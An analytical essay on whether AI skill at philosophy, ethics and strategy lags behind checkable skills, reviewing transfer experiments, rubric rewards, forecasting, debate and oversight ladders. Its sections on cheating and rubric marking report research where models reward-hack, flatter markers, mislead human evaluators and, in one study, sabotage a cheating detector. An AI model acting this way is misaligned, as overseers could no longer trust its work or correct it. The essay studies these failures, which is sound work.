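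Amodei's forecast conflicts with premise 3 less than it seems to, because he was estimating what AI will be able to do in ten years, while the argument is about which abilities arrive first. His figures are consistent with coding ability arriving eight years before the rest.

Amodei's optimism comes from the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction didn't help it much with other kinds of text. It trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the internet, and GPT-2 could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks. On this view, companies buy practice environments to cover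 a wide range of tasks, and don't need one for every skill.

The comparison has a weakness. When OpenAI widened the pretraining data, it added text on every subject, including philosophy, and every prediction could be checked exactly against the next word. Developers widen reinforcement learning mostly by adding other checkable subjects, so a model trained on a hundred of them still has to carry its skill over to one that isn't checkable.

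A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, argues that Amodei is mostly right because models often do well on tasks unlike those they trained on, although less well than on familiar ones. It adds that more tasks are verifiable than people might think, if we count the parts of larger tasks. Engineers planning a Mars mission, for example, can check the orbit and the fuel margin, but they can't check in the same way whether the mission is worth the risk to its crew.

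### What evolution never selected for

Evolution is the best-known example of an ability carrying over to tasks that nobody checked. Bentham's Bulldog points out that getting Newcomb's problem right didn't make people more likely to pass on their genes. If a superintelligent machine needs the kind of general reasoning that people went on to use for philosophy, it might also become good at philosophy without special training, though the blogger thinks either outcome is possible.

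Human history is evidence that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over, but also that progress on less checkable ones lags. People brought the same brains to physics and philosophy and reached much more agreement in physics, which fits premise 3.

The comparison between evolution and training is also loose. Natural selection rewarded success in every part of human life, including raising children, keeping allies and spotting liars, which is much broader training than proofs and programs. Amodei points out that a human brain starts with much inherited structure, whereas a language model starts from random weights. He places a model's training somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning.

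Unlike our ancestors, language models can read philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to pick up human intuitions from the text, and notes that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If some philosophical questions are out of reach for a system that has never felt anything, the blogger suggests building conscious AI to answer them. But models learn from reading by imitation, so what they learn this way isn't evidence that skill transfers from mathematics to philosophy.

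### Able to, and inclined to

Carlsmith distinguishes a system's capability, what it is able to do, from its disposition, what it is inclined to do. He expects AI to become capable of philosophy because a system better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy.

His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI advises a minister on a new law and can predict that she will approve it if she hears about the jobs first and reject it if she hears about the costs first. A superintelligent adviser would know better than we do where people, on reflection, would draw the line between informing her and manipulating her, but it might not be inclined to respect that line.

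The argument about capability is close to true by definition, so we can learn little from it about the years before AI is better at everything, the period premise 3 is about. Carlsmith allows that early systems may need specialized training data, particularly if abilities don't generalize well.

The distinction also makes experiments harder to interpret. A model that writes a poor essay on ethics may lack the ability to write a better one, or it may have the ability but not use it. In the second case, training on mathematics could improve its essays without teaching it any philosophy, by making it reason more carefully with what it had already read.

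### The trouble with measuring transfer

Models write well although no program can grade prose, and people sometimes cite this as proof that skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues, replying directly to Amodei's position, think direct training on writing explains it better, since developers can use people's reliable judgements of prose or a model's criticism of its own drafts. Such training wouldn't work for tasks that are hard to supervise.

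They also argue that nobody can directly measure how well skill transfers to a task that nobody can grade. They distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. The true task might be designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. To find out, researchers would need a way to grade its designs, and if they had one, they might not need the proxy.

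They suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of how models generalize that is good enough to predict transfer without measuring it, or get better at grading the true task. In the meantime, researchers could practise on questions that experts can grade and novices can't. For example, novices could supervise a model's training in chemistry while chemists marked the results. This could show how transfer works where a novice's judgement fails, but population ethics has no agreed experts to do the marking.

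### Experiments on small models

Researchers can still measure transfer between subjects where answers can be graded in some way. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from the web, in subjects including physics, finance and history. They trained some models on the whole collection and others only on its mathematics questions, using a small model to compare each answer with the key.

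The table gives the percentage of questions that a model with 14 billion weights answered correctly. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 38.9 | 43.4 |
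| SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics tests | 37.0 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

Training on mathematics alone produced 86% of the full mix's improvement on MMLU-Pro, but less than 60% on the other two general tests. With a smaller model, the shares were 82% on MMLU-Pro and 41% on SuperGPQA. Much of the skill therefore carried over, though how much depended on the test.

Ma and colleagues also compared their smaller General-Reasoner model with others trained from the same base model, which scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro. Of the two trained mainly on mathematics, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 59.4%, slightly above General-Reasoner's 58.9%, while SimpleRL scored 51.5% and did worse on GPQA than the base model. Nemotron-CrossThink, which trained on many subjects, scored 57.8%. The gap between the two mathematics models is larger than the gap between Open-Reasoner-Zero and either of the broadly trained models,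 so details of the training method may matter more than the range of subjects.

In the same paper, the 14-billion-weight model scored 46.1% on the philosophy questions in MMLU-Pro before training, 55.5% after SimpleRL's training on mathematics and 56.7% after General-Reasoner's training on all subjects. These gains are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they first appear, because a philosophy question gets into a multiple-choice exam only if its author thinks one answer is clearly right, as with a question about what Kant believed or whether an argument is valid. Nobody could write such a question about which principle of population ethics to give up. The scores show transfer from one checkable task to another, and the philosophy they cover is already listed as an exception in premise 2.

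Two other papers from 2025, *RLPR* and *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a separate checker and reward a model's reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. Models trained this way improved on both general and mathematical tests, and *RLPR* reports an average 1.6 points above General-Reasoner on seven benchmarks. The method extends training to subjects whose answers are hard to compare, but somebody still has to supply the reference answer, so it can't help where nobody knows the answer.

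In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill transfers to tasks without an answer key. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, with scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The rest of the training was nearly the same. The researchers then tested both copies on mathematics, code and open-ended requests.

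| Test | Before training | Trained on checked mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two open-ended tests, score a model by the percentage of its answers that an AI judge prefers to a fixed rival's. Training on mathematics improved the AlpacaEval score by 45% as much as chat training did, and the Arena-Hard score by 71% as much. For a model twice the size, the figures were 43% and 59%.

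Training on more checkable material closed little of the gap. A copy trained on checked questions from many subjects scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.9 for one trained on mathematics alone. General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3. If Amodei is right that training on a wider range of tasks helps models generalize, we would expect a bigger difference, although 230,000 questions are very few by a large company's standards and the models are tiny next to Anthropic's.

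As with R1's helpfulness scores, part of the chat model's lead may come from skill at pleasing AI graders. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, the chat model still won, but its lead on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points to 13. Neither judge could look up whether an answer was right. The chat model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting.

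Surprisingly, training on chat also improved mathematics and code. The chat model never saw a reference answer, but it did almost as well as the mathematics model on MATH500 and on code, and fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems. About 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of these gains. As in the experiment with random rewards, the training probably drew out ability that the model already had.

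Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Before training, the larger model scored 32.9 on code, far below the smaller one's 58.5, but after training on mathematics it scored 87.2. The larger model was probably no worse at programming, but didn't answer in the form the test required until training taught it to follow instructions. In mathematics, however, the researchers checked for this and found that badly formatted answers explained only about one point of the gain.

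Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at another. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat model a second round of training on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Another copy, trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions, fell from 43.4 to 10.1 on GPQA.

These experiments support premise 3 for small models and short training. Some skill carries over, sometimes most of it, but a model trained on checked answers doesn't do as well as one trained on the task itself. The experiments can't measure how much skill would carry over to a contested question in ethics, because nobody has a way to score the answers.

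### Cheating carries over too

Bad habits can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of trials. Another group that year trained models on examples of harmless cheating in tasks such as writing poems and short programs. The models then preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice.

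Anthropic's researchers had made the cheating likely by telling the model about possible tricks, so these rates don't apply to ordinary training. They also found that when the instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating seems to have given the model a general disposition to break rules only when the cheating itself was against the rules.

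Cheating would be harder to catch in philosophy than in code. A reader may never notice a weak premise hidden in the middle of a persuasive essay, and neither experiment shows how often a model trained on flawed tests would write such an essay.

### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he expected AI advice to extend to questions people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including some in philosophy. He thought progress was possible because some people do measurably better than others at tasks such as forecasting. Nobody can measure who does better in philosophy, so his plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, is to measure performance on other tasks and rely on the skill carrying over.

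1. Developers can build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways.
2. Tests on checkable questions can show which way of forming beliefs works best on those questions.
3. The way that works best on checkable questions also works best on the others.
4. The winning system will form its beliefs in the same way when people ask it about philosophy.

   *So people should trust the winning system's answers to philosophical questions.*

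The systems in the first premise would each follow a different "epistemic constitution", a set of principles for forming beliefs. One might give intuitions a lot of weight and another very little. They might also differ in how strongly they favor simple theories over ones that fit the data better, or in whether they give more weight to intuitions about particular cases than to intuitions about general principles. Developers would have to keep everything else the same, or one system might win only because it was trained on more text.

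The second premise is easy to satisfy when the constitutions affect the scores. If one system gets 82% of forecasting questions right and another gets 80%, the better one will score higher about 98% of the time in a test of 3,000 questions. But some differences between constitutions may not affect the scores. Suppose two systems reason identically about chemistry and the weather but give opposite answers on whether enough mild headaches can outweigh a death. They will get the same marks on every checkable question, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

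The third premise is the most doubtful. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason may differ between subjects. Scientists do well by looking for the simplest theory that fits their data, but the truth about ethics might not be simple. The blogger also accepts that starting intuitions may matter more than method, especially in ethics. Two systems with perfect logic would both deduce that Arrhenius's five principles conflict, but they could reject different ones because they started from different intuitions. Many excellent engineers show no gift for philosophy, which gives these doubts some support, though most of them have never tried it seriously.

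The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a system to be superintelligent might also give it better intuitions. For example, people neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture a million deaths, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have that bias. But this reply covers only intuitions we already know to be mistaken, and whether a million headaches can outweigh a death is not a question of bias in that sense. The blogger also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems. This would reduce the effect of any one system's quirks, but not of errors they had all learned from the same human writing.

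Carlsmith's suggestion is more modest and easier to accept. He thinks a lot of philosophy may be ordinary clear reasoning, along with logic, attention to evidence and perhaps some habits borrowed from subjects with objective answers, such as preferring simple theories. If so, training in those subjects would make an AI better at part of philosophy, even if the training couldn't supply the right starting points.

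The fourth premise concerns disposition. A system could reason carefully about forecasts because it has learned that someone will grade them, but tell people what they want to hear about ethics because nobody can grade those answers. The cheating experiments are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Researchers could test part of the third premise now by ranking models on their accuracy in mathematics and physics, then checking whether the ranking holds for forecasts of elections or wars. If the best way of forming beliefs changed between those subjects, researchers would have little reason to expect it to stay the same in ethics. If it didn't change, Shulman's proposal would look more promising, but extending the result to ethics would still be a guess, because ethical arguments, unlike elections, don't have results to check against.

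## Substitutes for a good checker

If skill learned on checkable tasks carries over only partly, developers who want a model to be good at philosophy or strategy will also have to train it on those subjects directly. The feedback can come from human ratings, a model that grades answers against a list of criteria, the outcomes of real events, or a person who judges a debate between models. According to premise 4, training with this feedback helps, but less than training with a test suite or an answer key.

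### Human ratings

Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same request. After many thousands of these choices, they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores of two answers into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

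If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning with these scores as its rewards, so a scoring model trained on a limited number of human judgements can grade millions of answers.

Training a model with a reward model built from people's preferences works well when people are good judges of the answers. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, it improved a small model's answers to open-ended requests much more than training on mathematics did.

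However, the scores predict what people will choose, which may not be what is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with an imperfect reward learned to exploit the weaknesses of human evaluators and persuade them of wrong answers. When the researchers repeated the training with a reward based on whether each answer was correct, the models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, the models had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

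In philosophy nobody has a perfect reward to compare with, so a developer wouldn't see this happening. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed essays, half with an obvious flaw and half with a subtle one, and a reader catches 90% of the obvious flaws but only 20% of the subtle ones. Then 45 flawed essays get good marks, and 40 of them have a subtle flaw. Training makes essays like those more common.

Developers can improve how people judge a model's work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, requiring models to point out the important decisions in their work, or using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They expect these measures to be insufficient for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

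### Marking against a rubric

A rubric breaks a judgement of quality into a list of smaller criteria, which a model can mark. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights this way on questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer gives 780 units as the full correction, but recommends only about 150 at first because correcting too quickly is dangerous.

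Another model reads the question and the reference answer and writes the rubric, which usually has seven or eight criteria. Each criterion has a label with a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the acidosis example, using the right formula and recommending about 150 units are essential. Explaining why the first dose is partial is important, commenting on the severity of the acidosis is optional, and failing to mention the risks of overcorrection is a pitfall.

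A marking model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program calculates the reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If the rubric contained only these five criteria, their weights would add up to 3.9. An answer that met both essential criteria and avoided the pitfall, but missed the other two, would earn 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or 0.74. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the marker the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better.

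They tested several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Marker's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marker's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
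| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points compared with a rating without a rubric, but about a third of that gain depended on already having a good answer. Developers have such answers for medicine, but in philosophy they would have to choose whose answer to use.

Part of the gain may also come from pleasing the marker, because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both gave the rewards during training and marked the HealthBench answers in the main comparison. Rubrics beat bare ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where a model can't score by pleasing a marker.

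### How models learn to please the marker

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, and had three leading models from different companies re-mark the same answers. At regular intervals, they counted how often all three leading models rejected the credit that a model in training had just begun to receive for a criterion.

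With the weak marker, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong marker, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Both markers made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, only implied the required claim, or mentioned something else on the same topic.

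Better marking didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three leading models compared answers from before and after training with the strong marker. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

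Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Their evidence is a correlation, and the judges were also AI models, so it doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline.

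Models can also exploit a marker's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as tricks that models learn in this kind of training. Some markers are even easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI judges approved an answer that was just a colon.

One way to detect such tricks is to mark each answer twice, once with the marker used in training and once with a stronger model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a marker that is too generous by a constant amount can't make one set of scores rise while the other falls. If that happens, the model is learning to please the training marker. But a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as the second marker.

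Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried changing the target before a model could learn to exploit it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, and an unchanging copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs. A story that beat five of the seven others in its group on a criterion such as plot earned a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. When they trained on only one criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. So they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight.

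Progress stalled within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric but continued past 1,000 with the changing one. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the changing rubric improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed one.

This weakens premise 4 a little, since a model improved a lot at an uncheckable task without human feedback or a stronger grader. But it started from a low level, and in comparisons judged by another AI, it still lost 60% of the time to a model twice its size that hadn't had this training.

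Rubrics can also be useful alongside checked answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which training on both kinds of reward worked better than training on either alone.

### A rubric for a philosophical essay

Suppose a developer wants a rubric for essays on the question "Should we reject the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion?" The total view implies that enough barely good lives could outweigh billions of excellent ones. With the labels and weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, the rubric might look like this:

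| Criterion | Label | Weight | Can a marker check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the total view and the repugnant conclusion correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Shows why the first implies the second | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains what a rival, such as the average view, would have to accept | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Answers the strongest objection to its own conclusion | Important | 0.7 | Partly |
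| Avoids treating a strong intuition as a proof | Pitfall | 0.9 | Mostly |

A marker can easily see whether an essay answers an objection, but deciding whether that objection is the strongest one takes philosophical judgement. A weak marker would probably give credit for answering any objection, which is the kind of mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Suppose that one essay rejects the total view, another defends it, and both meet all five criteria. Each earns 4.3 ÷ 4.3, or 1.0. A third essay that misses the last two criteria earns 2.7 ÷ 4.3, or 0.63. Training on this rubric would usefully teach a model to write more like the first two essays than the third. But at least one of the first two has the wrong answer, and the training would not favor either over the other.

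The developer could add a sixth criterion with a weight of 1.0, "Gives the intuition against the repugnant conclusion the weight it deserves." The two essays disagree about how much weight that is, so a marker has to apply its own view, and the model would learn that view. If the marker finds the intuition compelling, the essay that rejects the total view still earns 1.0, and the essay that defends it earns 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. If the marker distrusts the intuition, the scores are reversed.

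### Forecasting

Forecasting can make part of strategy checkable. A question such as "Will these two countries sign a trade agreement by June?" has an undisputed answer once June is over, and developers can train a model on thousands of settled questions. The model reads a question and the news up to some past date, then gives a probability. A common grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better.

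The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.21, a forecast of 50% gets 0.25, and a forecast of 100% gets 0.30. Luck affects the score on each question, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. But this error is random, so it slows learning without biasing it. In this respect, outcomes are better feedback than grades from a marker who favors long answers.

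The main difficulty is leakage, which occurs when a model can find out the answer to a past question. Its pretraining text may contain the answer, or a search may return an article updated after the event. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a set of questions that were all settled by 2026 includes "Will an earthquake of magnitude 9 strike Japan before 2050?" That question can only have been settled so early if the earthquake happened. A model that learns to spot such clues will score very well on past questions without becoming better at forecasting.

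Researchers can avoid leakage by asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes, but then the feedback is slow again. In 2024 Danny Halawi, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues reduced leakage by testing a system on questions that opened after its training data ended. The system searched the news and had been trained on examples of its own reasoning that led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites.

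AI systems have since caught up with many human forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions about future events, so leakage isn't a concern. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI won one of the cups. A single win doesn't prove that AI is better than the best human forecasters, because a tournament has a limited number of questions and the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. But progress has been much faster than we would expect if strategy as a whole were uncheckable.

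Forecasting covers only part of a strategist's job. After the Cuban missile crisis, one could check a forecast that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles within a month of a blockade, but not a forecast of what air strikes would have led to, because the United States never launched them. Forecasts also can't settle how much risk of nuclear war is worth taking to remove the missiles. A model trained on forecasting questions with known answers might become very good at advising on what is likely to happen, but it wouldn't learn from them which outcomes are worth pursuing.

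### Debate

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and the winner earns the reward. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If one of an essay's forty factual claims is false, the opposing copy can point to it, and the person doesn't have to check the other thirty-nine.

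In experiments published in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people and weaker models to choose between two answers to questions about a story they couldn't read. Two stronger models that could read the story debated the answers, and the judges could see which of their quotations from it were genuine. After reading a debate, people chose the right answer 88% of the time and the weaker models 76%. Without any help, they scored 60% and 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

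This is a good result, but the judges couldn't see the text, and the debaters could supply the parts that mattered. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate helped on questions about texts the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge could already see everything relevant. Philosophy is more like the second kind of task, since someone who can't decide whether to accept the repugnant conclusion usually has the relevant information already.

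Debate also works best when a hard question breaks down into easier ones. A debate about whether it is wrong to eat fish might depend on whether fish feel pain, whether buying less fish means fewer die, and how much a fish's pain matters compared with a person's enjoyment. Biologists and economists can help with the first two questions. The debaters can divide the third again, for example by asking whether pain is less bad for a less intelligent animal, but the judge still has to make a moral judgement.

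Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection about research. Most existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each sub-question, but on hard-to-supervise tasks experts will still disagree on some sub-questions. They add that dividing a question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true. Existing methods are also poor at combining uncertain verdicts that depend on each other.

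### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a form of scalable oversight designed for philosophy, called the escalating ladder. It has four steps:

1. Philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers train the models on these grades until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
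4. Developers build several lines of models this way and trust the answers on which they converge.

Carlsmith suggests starting in a similar way, with the best human judges evaluating philosophy that they couldn't have produced themselves. Researchers would then use scalable oversight to go beyond human judgement. He would also use tools that show how a model reached its conclusion, so that people could grade the reasoning process as well as the essay.

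The ladder depends on three assumptions.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. This is plausible, but today's readers of Parfit also have decades of commentary to guide them, which they wouldn't have for a new argument by a machine.

Motwani and colleagues tested a similar claim about fiction. A model wrote several stories and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the chosen stories with the first model's ordinary ones. It preferred the chosen stories more than half the time, and more often when the first model had more stories to choose from. So the models could recognise better stories than they usually wrote. No comparable result exists for philosophy, though researchers could get one by asking philosophers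 to rank anonymous essays by students and professors.

The evidence is mixed on whether this stays true at every rung. In the fiction experiments, the larger of two models gained more from choosing among its own stories, and training on their own comparisons also helped larger models more. The trained version beat the original 54.6% of the time for the smallest model and 75.2% for the largest. If that trend continued, the ladder would get easier to climb. But the largest model had only 14 billion weights, and each model judged its own stories or those of a copy of itself in training, not those of a more capable successor.

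The ladder requires each generation to judge a better one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a stronger model's. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability to recognise good philosophy might eventually stop exceeding the ability to do it, but would be a little surprised if this happened abruptly. A gradual decline would still cause trouble. If each generation passed on 90% of what makes philosophy good, only about 35% would be left after ten.

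Models that grade themselves can also drift without anyone noticing. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the rewards themselves kept rising. A small amount of outside checking often prevents this. In another study, getting the correct answers to 20% of the problems was enough, provided the researchers chose the right problems. On the ladder, the only outside checkers are human philosophers, and after the first few rungs they would be checking work by models that reason better than they do.

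The assumption that the ladder converges on the truth has no experimental support, and the essay rubric gives a reason to doubt it. If graders reward good reasoning and ignore conclusions, excellent essays for and against the total view get the same mark, so each generation could argue better than the last without the two sides coming any closer to agreement. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this possibility but replies that enough competence in philosophy may let a person see which moral theories are true, just as enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists could also test their ideas against fossils and, later, DNA.

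Agreement between several lines of models would be weaker evidence than it seems. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges would, because their errors are so similar. Agreement among nine lines of models might therefore be little stronger as evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

Researchers could make agreement more informative by giving the ladders different starting points. They could begin one with philosophers who accept the total view and another with philosophers who reject it, and tell both groups to ignore conclusions when grading. If the models' views converged over several generations, that would be some evidence that better reasoning leads to the same view from either starting point. If they stayed apart, either the philosophers had been rewarding agreement with their own views, or good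 reasoning doesn't settle the question.

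## How well current systems do philosophy, ethics and strategy

If the first four premises are right, AI should now compare less well with human experts in philosophy, ethics and strategy than in code and mathematics. In mathematics, models already solve nearly all the problems in one research-level benchmark. Philosophy has no answer key, so researchers have asked people to tell a model's work from a philosopher's, to say which is better, or to grade the model's work against a list of criteria.

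### Imitating a philosopher

Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), readers of philosophy blogs picked the right answer 48% of the time and experts on Dennett 51%. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) adds that there were 25 experts, and that people with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

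Experts on Dennett mistook a machine's answer for his about half the time. But a convincing answer only had to sound like Dennett, and the model had learned from his writings. The test shows how well a model can imitate a philosopher, which it could do without being able to find a mistake in his reasoning.

### Moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral judgements without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on several qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. But undergraduates wrote the human judgements, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's style.

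Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. The researchers recruited the raters online, according to Scientific American.

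Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that in this kind of study GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's answers in its training data, and laypeople may miss subtle flaws in moral reasoning. They therefore used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that the two would write in a similar style. Their raters included 17 experts (academics and clergy), business students and people recruited online. No rater knew who had written which advice.

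Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online recruits picked it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and experts 55.5%. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 anywhere between about a third and three quarters.

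These results are evidence against a lag, because a model from 2023 was competitive with a well-known ethicist. But they cover only one kind of ethics, because readers write to the column mostly about family, friends and work, where sensible people agree about much of what good advice should mention. We can't infer from this how well the model would handle a choice between Arrhenius's principles.

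### Better, or more persuasive?

All these studies measure what people prefer. Where nobody can check an answer, a high rating may show only that the answer was persuasive. In June 2026, researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If readers prefer a model's essay on free will to a philosopher's, the model may have reasoned better, or it may just be more persuasive.

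Mathematicians don't have this problem, because a proof assistant rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it is. In philosophy, researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model to argue both sides of Newcomb's problem, then giving half the readers its case for taking one box and the other half its case for taking both. If both groups said the model was probably right, their ratings couldn't be reliable, since at most one side is right. Researchers could also insert a subtle mistake into a good argument and see whether readers lowered their ratings.

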